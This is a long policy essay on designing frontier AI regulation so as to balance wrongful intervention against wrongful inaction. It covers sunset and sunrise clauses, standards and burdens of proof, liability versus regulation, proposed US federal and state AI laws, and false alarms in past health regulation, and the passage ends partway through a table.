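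OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does address internal risk. A model that reaches the "High" capability level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. But the Critical requirement took effect too late to prevent the Hugging Face incident in July, because OpenAI first placed a model at that level in September, in *Path to Astra*.

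OpenAI has since changed its approach. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company paused some training and evaluation and now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

*Certified Safe* would go further by requiring a regulator's permission before a developer starts any very large training run. This would close much of the gap, but every developer planning a run above the size limit would have to apply, including those whose models turn out to be safe. It would also be hard to enforce, and the proposal lists unauthorised internal use among its main challenges.

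A complete ban on internal use would also prevent a developer from repairing a model's safeguards or running a second test that could show whether the first alarm was false, because both require running the model. Within a company, strict isolation and close monitoring are therefore usually better first steps than a hold. They should be in place before the first dangerous-capability test, since the Hugging Face incident happened during such a test.

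## Setting expiry dates and reviews

A regulator can lift the restriction on one model as soon as good test results come in, but the statute behind the restriction stays in force until the legislature changes it. A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. This limits how long a wrongful intervention can last, but it can also cause wrongful inaction by ending a rule that people still need.

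### How a sunset clause works

Supporters of a federal bill in the United States have to get it through committees, both chambers of Congress and a possible veto, while opponents need to win at only one of these stages. Once the law is in force, opponents have to get a repeal through every stage. A sunset clause gives opponents the advantage again on the expiry date. A company that likes a licensing rule because it keeps out competitors then has to win a new vote to preserve the rule.

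The legal scholar Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. He argues that temporary laws reduce the harm from mistakes when the first decision is likely to be wrong, because lawmakers know more by the time they vote again. When it is likely to be right, the second vote mostly adds work and gives opponents another chance to end a good law.

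Gersen thinks temporary laws especially suit new risks. People often overestimate a danger they have just discovered, particularly if it could be catastrophic, and politicians struggle to resist demands for action. A temporary law lets them act without making a long commitment while everyone is alarmed. If a disaster led to a hurried, overly broad AI law, an expiry date would reduce the harm. He adds that people may underestimate a risk before anything has gone wrong, so it isn't always better to wait until they are calm.

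Another advantage of expiry dates is that lobbyists have to return to lawmakers at each renewal. If an AI developer exaggerates the cost of a safeguard to defeat a rule, lawmakers can remember this when the developer next wants something. This matters in AI because developers know much more about their models than lawmakers do.

But a sunset clause can make a bad law easier to pass. Opponents may fight less hard against a three-year rule than a permanent one, and Gersen cites anecdotal evidence of this. Wrongful interventions would then be shorter but more frequent.

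### The danger that a needed rule lapses

In this illustrative example, there is a 60 percent chance that people will still need a rule on its expiry date. If they don't, keeping it costs $2 billion a year. The legislature would repeal a needless permanent rule only 20 percent of the time, but would let a needless temporary one lapse 80 percent of the time. The sunset clause therefore saves, on average,

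**0.4 × 0.6 × $2 billion = $480 million a year**

A permanent rule would still be in force whenever people needed it, but lawmakers might mistakenly let a temporary one lapse through neglect or under pressure from lobbyists. The table shows how likely that mistake can be before the sunset clause does more harm than good.

| Yearly loss if a needed rule lapses | Highest acceptable chance of a mistaken lapse |
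|---|---|
| $2 billion | 40% |
| $10 billion | 8% |
| $100 billion | 0.8% |

Few legislatures can be relied on to renew a needed rule more than 99 times in 100. A simple sunset clause is therefore risky for a rule that prevents catastrophes, though reasonable for one against recoverable harms.

Even a short lapse can do permanent harm. If a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models expired for a month while lawmakers negotiated, a developer could lawfully publish them, and the release could not be undone. When lawmakers can't agree in time, a brief extension can prevent a lapse. About half of the powers in the PATRIOT Act, the 2001 antiterrorism law, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them for three months and then renewed most of them in March 2006.

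An expiry date can also make a rule less effective while it is in force. Gersen warns that companies may put off expensive changes if they expect a law to lapse. The law then seems to achieve little, and the legislature may end it even though it would have worked as a permanent law. For example, a developer might wait for a three-year security requirement to expire instead of strengthening its security.

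Gersen concludes that temporary laws are better for learning when the new information comes from outside sources, such as scientific research, than when it comes from how companies respond to the law. A legislature that passes a temporary AI law could therefore learn a lot about what models can do before the law expires, but it might be misled about how well the law's safeguards would work if they were permanent.

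### What legislatures do when laws expire

In 1994, Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban lapse. A newspaper report cited by Gersen attributed the lapse to election-year politics and lobbying by the National Rifle Association. Whether the lapse was an error depends on what the ban had achieved. An AI rule that a rich industry dislikes would probably face similar pressure when it came up for renewal.

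Other temporary laws have lasted much longer than their first term. In 1978, Congress passed a five-year law authorising independent counsels, prosecutors who investigate senior officials. It renewed the law several times, including in 1994, before letting it lapse. In 1998, Congress temporarily barred states from taxing internet access, and it later extended the ban. In 2003, a senator called the ban a "supposedly temporary law".

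These cases do not show how carefully Congress considered the evidence, and Gersen finds that the quality of review varies greatly. Congress kept a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it hardly affected hiring, but let a tax break for employer-funded legal services expire in 1992. It rewrote much of the Superfund law on toxic waste when renewing it in 1986, but has renewed other programmes by changing only the date. Gersen's examples show that lawmakers do not always renew laws out of habit, but he had no comprehensive count of how often they do.

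The evidence from Israel is more systematic. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports on his study of temporary laws in the Knesset, the country's parliament. Their share of all new laws rose from 3.49 percent in the first Knesset to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth. Contrary to a common belief among scholars, most of the temporary laws he studied expired. But his findings also challenge the idea that temporary laws are associated with experimentation and better regulation. Sunset clauses may therefore be effective at removing laws without helping legislators learn from them.

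The legal scholar Kysar (2011) also doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. American states tried a broader version. After the first state passed a general sunset law in 1976, about half the states adopted some form of periodic review for their agencies, but the reviews took a lot of work and enthusiasm soon faded. According to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen quotes, the reviews abolished only trivial regulations, which legislatures would probably have repealed anyway.

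A legislature writing AI rules should not expect an expiry date alone to produce a serious review. It can make one more likely by writing the review questions into the original law, paying someone independent to answer them, and requiring the answers several months before the renewal vote. For a licensing rule, the questions might be how many models the agency held back, what a second test later showed about them, and how long safe models had to wait for a license.

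### Rules that start or tighten automatically

Legislative inertia can also help prevent wrongful inaction if a law contains a duty that takes effect on a future date, or gets stricter in steps, unless lawmakers stop it. For cases where regulators cannot make informed predictions about an innovation, the legal scholar Ranchordás (2015) recommends temporary rules that regulators test and review systematically, and "sunrise clauses", which set out legal requirements, such as safety measures, before they apply. She argues that sunrise clauses give innovators time to adjust without holding back innovation.

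A compute threshold could tighten automatically. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and training becomes three times as efficient each year. The law could divide the threshold by three every January unless the regulator published a decision to leave it unchanged. If the regulator did nothing, the rule would keep covering roughly the same capabilities. But if efficiency improved more slowly than expected, the rule would cover more and more safe models until somebody intervened.

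The choice between automatic expiry and automatic tightening depends on which error is worse and which the legislature is more likely to leave uncorrected. A single law can use both. For instance, it could require better security for model weights from 2028 and end the requirement in 2033 unless lawmakers renew it. This would give developers time to build the security and the legislature time to see whether it worked. However, a delayed start date has the same weakness as an expiry date, because developers who expect their lobbyists to postpone the duty may not prepare for it.

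Automatic tightening is safer if lawmakers can stop a mistake quickly. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar, 2019) describes devices that can help Congress change policy despite gridlock, such as procedures that remove the threat of a filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a bill. A guaranteed vote on each tightening step would make it easier to stop both needless and necessary steps, so it is more useful when lawmakers have good evidence by the time they vote.

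### Comparing the designs

| Design | What happens if nobody acts? | Main danger | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | The rule ends | A needed rule lapses | Rules against recoverable harms |
| Expiry tied to evidence | The rule continues until a named finding | Nobody does the research | Restrictions that a clear test could show to be needless |
| Review, with the rule continuing by default | The rule continues | The review becomes a formality | Protection against irreversible harm |
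| Review, with a milder rule as the default | The strictest duties end | Either error, in a less severe form | Licensing of uncertain value |
| Short emergency order | The order ends within weeks | Officials keep reissuing it | An alarm that needs a quick response |
| Automatic start or tightening | The rule gets stricter | A needless duty takes effect | Dangers that grow as models improve |

Tying a rule's expiry to evidence avoids an arbitrary date, but someone has to produce the evidence. A US telecommunications law, for example, required the Federal Communications Commission to review its rules for telecommunications companies every two years from 1998 and decide whether competition had made them unnecessary. An AI law could end a restriction once independent testers found that the restricted model added little to what people could already get elsewhere. If no tester had both funding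 and access to the model, the restriction would become permanent in practice. Setting a fixed date for the test and having the regulator pay for it would help.

A good compromise is often to schedule a review and let a milder rule remain in force if the legislature doesn't act. For example, a law's licensing requirement could expire while its duties to test models and report incidents remain. If licensing was unnecessary, most of the burden ends without any action by the legislature. If it was necessary, the lapse is still dangerous, but the government continues to learn what new models can do and can respond faster.

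Emergency orders should have the shortest terms because officials issue them with the least evidence. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests that an agency facing an imminent catastrophic risk could impose provisional remedies that end after a set period unless a court upholds them. The law should also stop officials from reissuing an order each time it expires. It could require new evidence for a second order, or allow only one extension, for instance if a court has not had time to decide.

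### Choosing the period

A rule needs to last long enough for companies to comply, then for researchers to gather evidence on whether it works, and then for lawmakers to use that evidence. If the term is shorter, lawmakers will have to vote again based on the same guesses they made at the start.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that House members released in June 2026, offers some realistic intervals for setting an expiry date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that large developers would need their first independent audit within a year of enactment and another every six months. Three audits could therefore take two years. If analysts then needed six months to study the results and Congress another six to act, the shortest useful term for the audit duty would be about three years.

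Three years is too long to go without reviewing a technical threshold. If training efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 27 in that time.

A law can resolve this conflict by letting some of its parts last longer than others. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) observe that specific rules are easier to enforce but can quickly go out of date, while general principles adapt better. They recommend starting mainly with principles, under close supervision, and adding more specific rules as regulators learn. The general duty to keep catastrophic risk low could then last for many years, while the regulator updated the required tests every few months. This approach depends on a competent regulator, since a developer could otherwise interpret a vague principle to suit itself.

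For technical details, a simple formula helps to choose the interval between reviews. Frequent reviews cost more, but each error lasts about half an interval on average before the next review corrects it. The best interval in years is roughly

**√(2 × cost of a review / (yearly chance that the detail becomes wrong × yearly loss while it is wrong))**

Suppose a review costs $50 million, a threshold has a 25 percent chance of becoming wrong each year, and a wrong threshold costs $400 million a year. The best interval between reviews is then about one year. If thresholds went out of date four times as fast, the best interval would be about six months rather than three, because more frequent reviews also cost more.

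The formula assumes that a review leads to a correction. A report that nobody has to act on costs just as much to write but may save nothing. The cost of a review should also include its effect on companies, which may delay useful investments until they know what the next version of the rule will require.

### Reviews in AI laws and proposals

Under the draft Great American AI Act, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would recommend each year whether to update key definitions, starting by 1 January 2028. California's frontier safety law, SB 53, contains a similar requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Annual reviews are frequent enough to show when a threshold is going out of date. But a definition changes only when lawmakers or officials act on the recommendation, so how quickly they act also matters.

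Anthropic proposes that a government agency review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. The rules would first cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. With efficiency tripling every year, an annual review that led to prompt updates would keep the compute threshold within a factor of about three of its original strictness.

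The proposal also requires developers to publish risk reports every six months, and more often if AI progress accelerates, which is a sensible way to adjust the timetable. But it sets no default for the review of coverage, so the old criteria remain if the agency misses it. A legislature could make the rules tighten automatically if it worried more about missing dangerous models, or make the duties lapse for developers below a certain size if it worried more about needless burdens.

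### Time limits on bans against regulation

An expiry date on a ban on regulation limits wrongful inaction. In 2025, Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, and a later compromise reduced the term to five. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. The moratorium would have protected developers from mistaken state laws, but it would also have blocked useful ones whatever the evidence showed, unless Congress passed another law to end it early. The ten-year version would also have reduced the evidence available in 2035, because states could not have tried different rules in the meantime.

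The harm from a temporary ban on state rules grows faster than the ban's length. Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance that a permanent need will arise for a state rule that the ban forbids. On average, people would go without that rule for about five months under a three-year ban and almost four years under a ten-year ban. The ten-year ban is a little over three times as long but does about nine times as much harm.

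The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws for three years, but only those that specifically regulate the development of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the largest effect on laws such as the frontier safety statutes of California, New York and Illinois. The override is therefore much narrower than the failed moratorium, but it still covers the state rules most relevant to catastrophic risk.

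The draft would replace those laws with federal duties, so developers would still have rules to follow even if states did not act. Its critics think the federal duties are too weak to justify giving up the state laws. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the bill turns a minimum standard into a maximum and prevents states from responding to new harms. Anthropic recommends that Congress preempt state law only if it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the strictest measures in the company's framework, and then only for specific functions.

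The three-year limit weakens Carson's objection but does not remove it. It would return the decision to Congress at about the time the first few audits could show how well the federal duties worked, and states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing. But three years is a long time at the current pace of AI development, and Congress repeatedly extended the internet tax ban, which shows that a temporary override of state law can last much longer than its original term.

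Preemption remained in later proposals. In July 2026, the draft's sponsors introduced a successor bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, it would override state laws that impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, and that their draft would also override state AI laws.

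When a bill overrides state rules and creates federal ones, the override should end no later than the federal duties that justify it, including when Congress extends either. If the override outlasted those duties, developers would have no safety rules in the areas it covered, and states could not write their own.

Combining everything in one bill can also make renewal harder. The June draft would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Roll Call reports that political objections to a federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal of that law. Renewal of a frontier AI rule could likewise be delayed by a dispute unrelated to its merits. A separate renewal vote, with a short automatic extension if Congress misses the deadline, would make a lapse less likely.

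## Deciding who acts, on what proof and under which law

Even if a rule has an expiry date, someone has to apply it while it is in force and needs to know how much evidence is enough. The side that bears the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the decision-maker may act. Changing the burden or the standard trades wrongful intervention against wrongful inaction, even if the safety duties stay the same.

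### How strong the evidence should be

In American civil cases, the claimant usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Criminal cases require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. "Clear and convincing" evidence falls between the two, and some people loosely put it at 75 percent. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) finds that lawyers have justified the civil standard mainly by the lack of an obvious reason to choose another. He points out that nobody would decide on surgery this way, without considering the consequences of each error.

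In *The Easterbrook Theorem*, Wright and Mungan bring such consequences into antitrust by looking for the standard of proof that minimises the expected cost of both errors. Their answer is the same critical ratio as for AI tests, with harmless and harmful firms in place of safe and dangerous models. If the two errors cost the same, the ratio gives the "more likely than not" standard. The theorem is that if wrongful condemnation costs more, as Easterbrook assumed, the court should demand stronger evidence than that. If at least half the firms are harmless, the theorem also holds under a looser reading of the civil standard, which requires only that harmful firms produce the kind of evidence before the court more often than harmless ones do.

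Wright and Mungan take Easterbrook's assumption as given, so their proof does not support a high standard where that assumption is false. For a possible catastrophe, the same formula gives a standard below "more likely than not". In the worked example, where a wrongful hold costs $20 billion and a catastrophe $2 trillion, one alarm raises the probability of danger to 8.3 percent, easily enough to justify a hold. A court applying the civil standard would refuse to order one until a third alarm, because until then the model is still probably safe. Yet after two independent alarms the probability of danger is already 45 percent, and the expected loss is $900 billion from releasing the model and $11 billion from holding it.

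Lawmakers can avoid this and keep the familiar standard by applying it to a different fact. They could require the government to show that a model more likely than not poses at least a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, rather than that it will more likely than not cause one. A numerical threshold is safer than a word such as "significant", which one judge may read as 1 percent and another as 30 percent.

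### Effects before any case arises

Wright and Mungan's proof treats the behaviour of firms as fixed, whereas Kaplow asks how the prospect of a penalty changes it. A lower standard of proof deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones, because people fear that a court will punish them by mistake. He concludes that the standard should be low when this would discourage little useful activity and the harmful acts are extremely damaging and easy to deter. It should be high when a low one would discourage a lot of useful activity and the harm is small or hard to deter.

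The number of wrongful penalties is a poor measure of wrongful intervention because it leaves out the harmless projects that developers abandon for fear of being penalised. Suppose developers are considering 1,000 harmless projects. Under a low standard of proof, the agency wrongly penalises 20 percent of the projects that go ahead, and developers abandon 800 out of fear of this. The agency then penalises 40 of the remaining 200. Under a higher standard, it penalises only 10 percent and developers abandon only 200, so it penalises 80 of the remaining 800. The number of wrongful penalties doubles, but 600 more harmless projects go ahead.

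Fines and bans also stop different projects. The threat of a fine mainly discourages the projects from which developers expect to gain least, since they will risk a fine for the others. A ban based on misleading evidence is as likely to stop the most valuable project as the least valuable. Wrongly banning a project therefore tends to do more harm than deterring one with the threat of a fine. But a fine may not stop a dangerous project that is very profitable.

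Kaplow treats licences, drug approvals and merger reviews as a separate case because they mainly control future conduct. Deciding them is much like choosing a medical treatment, and the threshold formula applies with little need to estimate deterrence. Many AI decisions are mixed. Withdrawing a model, for example, prevents harm from that model and also warns other developers. A legislature could reasonably set a low standard for a temporary hold, which protects people from what the model might do next, and a higher one for a fine, which works only by changing how developers behave.

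### Approval, orders and liability

A law can assign the burden of proof in three main ways.

| Arrangement | Who must prove what? | What happens if the evidence is unclear? | More likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The developer must show that the model is safe | The model stays off the market | Wrongful intervention |
| Agency order | The government must show that the model is dangerous | The model stays available | Wrongful inaction |
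| Liability after harm | Victims must show that the model harmed them, and often that the developer was careless | The developer pays nothing | Wrongful inaction, especially if the harm is very large |

Delay has the same effect as unclear evidence. A slow agency keeps safe models off the market under the first arrangement and leaves dangerous ones available under the second.

To continue the illustrative example, suppose that tests are inconclusive for 300 models, three of which are dangerous. If developers bear the burden of proof, the regulator holds back all 300, and the 297 wrongful holds cost about $5.9 trillion. If the government bears it, all 300 go on sale, and the three dangerous models cause catastrophes that cost $6 trillion. Now suppose that the models go only to vetted users, which costs $2 billion for each safe model and prevents 80 percent of the harm from the dangerous ones.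 The total falls to about $1.8 trillion. How a model is treated while tests are inconclusive may therefore matter more than who bears the burden of proof.

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence exists. If the government must prove danger, a developer may benefit from running few tests. If the developer must prove safety, it has a reason to run more tests, but also to choose ones that make the model look good.

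#### How applicants change a regulator's errors

Drug approval provides examples of both errors. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, cite an FDA scientist's memorandum suggesting that the arthritis drug Vioxx caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003. The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004. They also cite an estimate that the late arrival of a heart drug caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year, but caution that the estimate did not rest on rigorous statistics.

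Carpenter and Ting use a game-theoretic model to study how a regulator's errors depend on what firms choose to submit. In the model, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does. It can submit the product, run another test with public results, or give up. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm and sees only the test results and the firm's choices. It can deter firms from submitting the worst products, but it can't reliably separate good products from those just below its standard, so it sometimes rejects good products and approves bad ones.

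The cost of testing changes which firms these errors affect. A firm with a weak product is tempted to submit it early if more tests would be expensive. The regulator knows this and rejects more early submissions from firms with high testing costs, which are mostly small. After short testing, wrongful rejections fall mainly on small firms, while wrongful approvals are more common for large ones. After long testing the pattern reverses, because a small firm that has paid for many tests seems confident in its product, so the regulator trusts it more.

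When applying costs more, the regulator wrongly approves more of the products that firms submit, because it takes a firm's willingness to pay as a sign of quality and approves more often. Lawmakers should therefore not assume that an expensive application process makes approval safer.

Carpenter and Ting test their predictions about wrongful approvals on FDA decisions. In a sample of 1,071 drugs, they treat a later withdrawal in at least one other highly developed country as a sign of error. About 6 percent of the drugs met this criterion. Among large firms' drugs with long development times, those from more experienced firms were less likely to be withdrawn, as predicted. The evidence for the prediction about short development times is much weaker and comes mainly from a separate sample of only 18 drugs, where the sign of error was a serious label change.

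A frontier AI regulator would have few applicants. Nearly all would be large and many would be in a hurry, and the model predicts relatively many wrongful approvals for such applicants. But the model also assumes that every test result is public, and for that to be true, an approval law would have to make developers register their tests before running them.

#### When the developer cannot pay

Liability does not require an official to predict what will go wrong. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and it usually understands its product better than a regulator does. This works less well when the harm is larger than the developer could ever pay. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the working version of an article he published in 1984, shows how much less. In his model, a company takes only as much care as would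 be right for a harm equal to

**chance of being sued × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets**

Suppose a developer is worth $90 billion and its model could cause a $2 trillion catastrophe. If victims have a 50 percent chance of being able to trace the harm to the developer and sue, the developer will take the care appropriate to a $45 billion loss, about 2 percent of the actual loss.

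A negligence rule, under which the developer pays only if it was careless, can reduce the problem. Suppose a $600 million safeguard would cut the risk of the catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and that victims would certainly sue. If the developer has to pay whether or not it was careful, the safeguard saves it only $450 million on average, so the developer will not buy it. Under a negligence rule, buying the safeguard frees the developer from liability, which saves it $900 million on average, so it will buy the safeguard. But it would still refuse a $2 billion safeguard with the same effect, even though society would gain $10 billion.

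Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator cannot tell how much harm each company might do, so it sets a single standard that is too strict for low-risk companies and too lenient for high-risk ones. Shavell finds that it is often best to combine regulation with liability and set the standard lower than under regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits leads the riskier companies to do more than the minimum. If companies' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, however, liability adds nothing, and the standard should be the same as under regulation alone.

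An engineered epidemic seems to fit that last case, since the losses could far exceed any company's assets and the source might be hard to trace. Faulty code from an AI assistant is much better suited to liability because the customer knows who supplied it and the developer can usually pay. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell adds administrative costs to the comparison.

### Anthropic's menu of powers

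In June 2026, Anthropic proposed several ways for a government to block dangerous models while limiting the abuse of that power. An agency would review developers' reports and the work of independent evaluators, and could act on four kinds of violation:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
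- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases it could also seek limits on models already in use. Anthropic presents its protections against overreach as options that lawmakers can combine.

| Option | Error it reduces | Error it may increase |
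|---|---|---|
| The agency must go to court | Wrongful intervention, because a judge checks the evidence first | Wrongful inaction while the case is pending |
| Provisional orders that lapse unless a court upholds them | Wrongful inaction while the case is pending | Wrongful intervention for a short time, or wrongful inaction if the court is late |
| The agency may act only on listed violations | Wrongful intervention based on an official's guess or grudge | Wrongful inaction when a danger is not on the list |
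| Equal treatment of equally capable models, with fast appeals | Either error, where favouritism causes it | Either error, if the agency repeats an early misjudgement for consistency |

Waiting for a court to rule can be expensive. Suppose a ruling takes six months, the model has an 8.3 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would cause a $2 trillion catastrophe at some point over five years, with every time equally likely. Leaving the model available during the case then adds an expected loss of about $17 billion. A provisional order avoids most of this loss if the agency can issue it within days.

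Limiting the agency to listed violations is the most consequential option, because the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. If government testers found a danger that both the developer and the independent evaluator had missed, the agency could do nothing. A legislature could solve this by letting government testers serve as qualified evaluators, so that their findings count. Anthropic itself suggests that a government agency should ideally be able to do evaluators' work. It also recognises that developers may look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases.

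The first three violations are easier to prove than the fourth because the agency does not have to estimate how dangerous a model is to prove them. This makes enforcement faster, but the agency could also hold back a safe model because of a missing report. A short period to correct the mistake, with a fine for missing the deadline, would usually do less harm than an immediate ban.

Anthropic has an interest in these rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists it among the few companies they would cover, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk. It would therefore benefit from the equal-treatment option, which forbids an agency to disadvantage a developer on grounds unrelated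 to its models' evaluations or dangerous capabilities. The option may still be good, because governments can misuse a power to block products. Lawmakers should judge it by whether it would also protect Anthropic's competitors.

People who fear wrongful intervention can object that the agency could restrict a model before it had harmed anyone. Wright and Mungan, who write about monopolies, want courts in high-tech cases to rely on evidence of actual harm rather than speculation about potential harm. That standard is sensible in monopoly cases, where the harm is a higher price, but it is a poor one for a model whose first harm could be an epidemic.

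The opposite objection is that developers could release models without permission. The agency might discover a violation only once the model was in use, when nobody could recall published weights. The objection is strong for models with published weights and weaker for hosted ones. A legislature could address much of it by requiring approval only for publishing the weights of highly capable models.

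### The laws in force and those about to be

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate nationwide, including in those states.

The California, New York and Illinois laws rely mainly on disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the California and New York laws, and parts of the European Union's AI Act, generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Illinois also requires independent verification, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an annual independent audit.

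The deadlines and penalties differ too. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, where the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. According to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the penalty in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, so victims cannot sue under it. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of $500 million in annual revenue and 0.01 percent of $10 billion.

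The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Duty in Illinois | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, from 2028 | Large developers | Publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
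| Report on each new model | All frontier developers | Describe the model's uses and restrictions; large developers must also summarise its catastrophic risks |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers | Report within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Internal use | Large developers | Send the state a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
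| Annual audit, from 2028 | Large developers | Hire an independent auditor and publish a redacted report |

The audit examines whether a developer has met the Act's requirements, not whether its models are safe enough to release. The Act lets each developer choose its own risk thresholds and safeguards, so a developer could pass the audit by following a weak framework. The audit is more useful against a developer that promises strong safeguards but doesn't provide them.

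From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement covers details such as the company's addresses and major owners. This requirement could delay a safe model over missing paperwork, but it would not stop a dangerous one whose developer had complied.

### Whether disclosure is enough

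Disclosure laws mostly limit the harm from wrongful intervention, because a developer can publish a report and still release its model on time. Most of the expense is a decision cost that developers bear whether the model is safe or dangerous. These laws seem to leave much wrongful inaction in place, but disclosure can also change behaviour in the way Kaplow describes. A developer may hold back a safe model because one test result would look alarming in public, or it may skip a test that could produce such a result. Skipping the test is worse, because the developer then knows less about the danger.

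Disclosure can also prevent some harm. A company that has to describe its risks may fix a weakness before reporting it, and employees and investors may object to a reckless release. Published reports help victims who sue under ordinary law show what the developer knew. This raises the chance of a successful lawsuit in Shavell's formula, but it does not increase the assets from which the developer could pay.

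In the worked example, releasing every model costs an average of $20 billion per model. If disclosure costs $50 million per model and leads developers to repair or withhold one dangerous model in ten, it saves $2 billion per model, 40 times its cost, but $18 billion of expected harm remains. A regulator that held every model that set off an alarm would reduce the total to about $4 billion per model. To do as well, disclosure alone would have to stop about 80 percent of dangerous models, which seems unlikely when the fines are so small.

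These figures are based on a useful test and a very large possible loss. If the catastrophe cost $200 billion, holding models after an alarm would do slightly more harm than releasing them all, and disclosure would be the better policy even if it stopped only a few dangerous models. Supporters of disclosure laws therefore have a good case if they think catastrophes are much smaller or rarer than in the example, or that the tests are poor.

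Anthropic supported the state laws, but it argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough. It wants governments to have more authority to block dangerous models than current law gives them, although it accepts that they could start with a lighter approach. The reports required by disclosure laws would make this authority easier to use. In Illinois, a developer can publish evidence that its model is dangerous and still release it if its own framework allows this. A legislature could close that gap by letting an agency order a short hold whenever a developer's own report or audit reveals a serious risk. The developers of most safe models would have no new duties.

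## Finding out afterwards which error was made

An agency that holds back a model often can't tell afterwards whether it was right. Whether the model was safe or dangerous, it stays off the market and nothing terrible happens.

### Why the two errors leave different traces

Wrongful inaction often has victims who can be counted. If an attacker uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, investigators can find out which patients died and perhaps which model the attacker used. The victims of wrongful intervention mostly don't know that they are victims. If a regulator holds back a research tool and a cure comes a year late as a result, a patient who needed it will blame the disease rather than the regulator's decision.

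Occasionally someone who loses access to a model does come forward. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion, a start-up that makes technology for lawsuits, sued the US government on 23 June. Legion knew what it had lost because it had already used Claude Fable 5, and it would have had nothing to sue over if Anthropic had never released the model.

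In the worked example used to set the threshold, the regulator holds 1,080 of 10,000 models, 990 of them safe, and misses ten dangerous ones. If nobody tests the held models again, the public sees ten catastrophes and 1,080 holds after which nothing happened. Critics can call all the holds false alarms while supporters call them all successes. The ten catastrophes are the only errors anyone can prove, so the regulator will face pressure to become stricter even if its threshold is already the best one.

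### Counting false alarms

Health and environmental regulation has a longer record to examine. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) checked 88 alleged cases of needless regulation, from acid rain to breast implants, against later research. It counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave high confidence that the risk did not exist.

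Only four cases qualified as false alarms: the crop disease Southern corn leaf blight, swine flu, the sweetener saccharin and food irradiation. A later chapter by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, lists the verdict on every case.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 |
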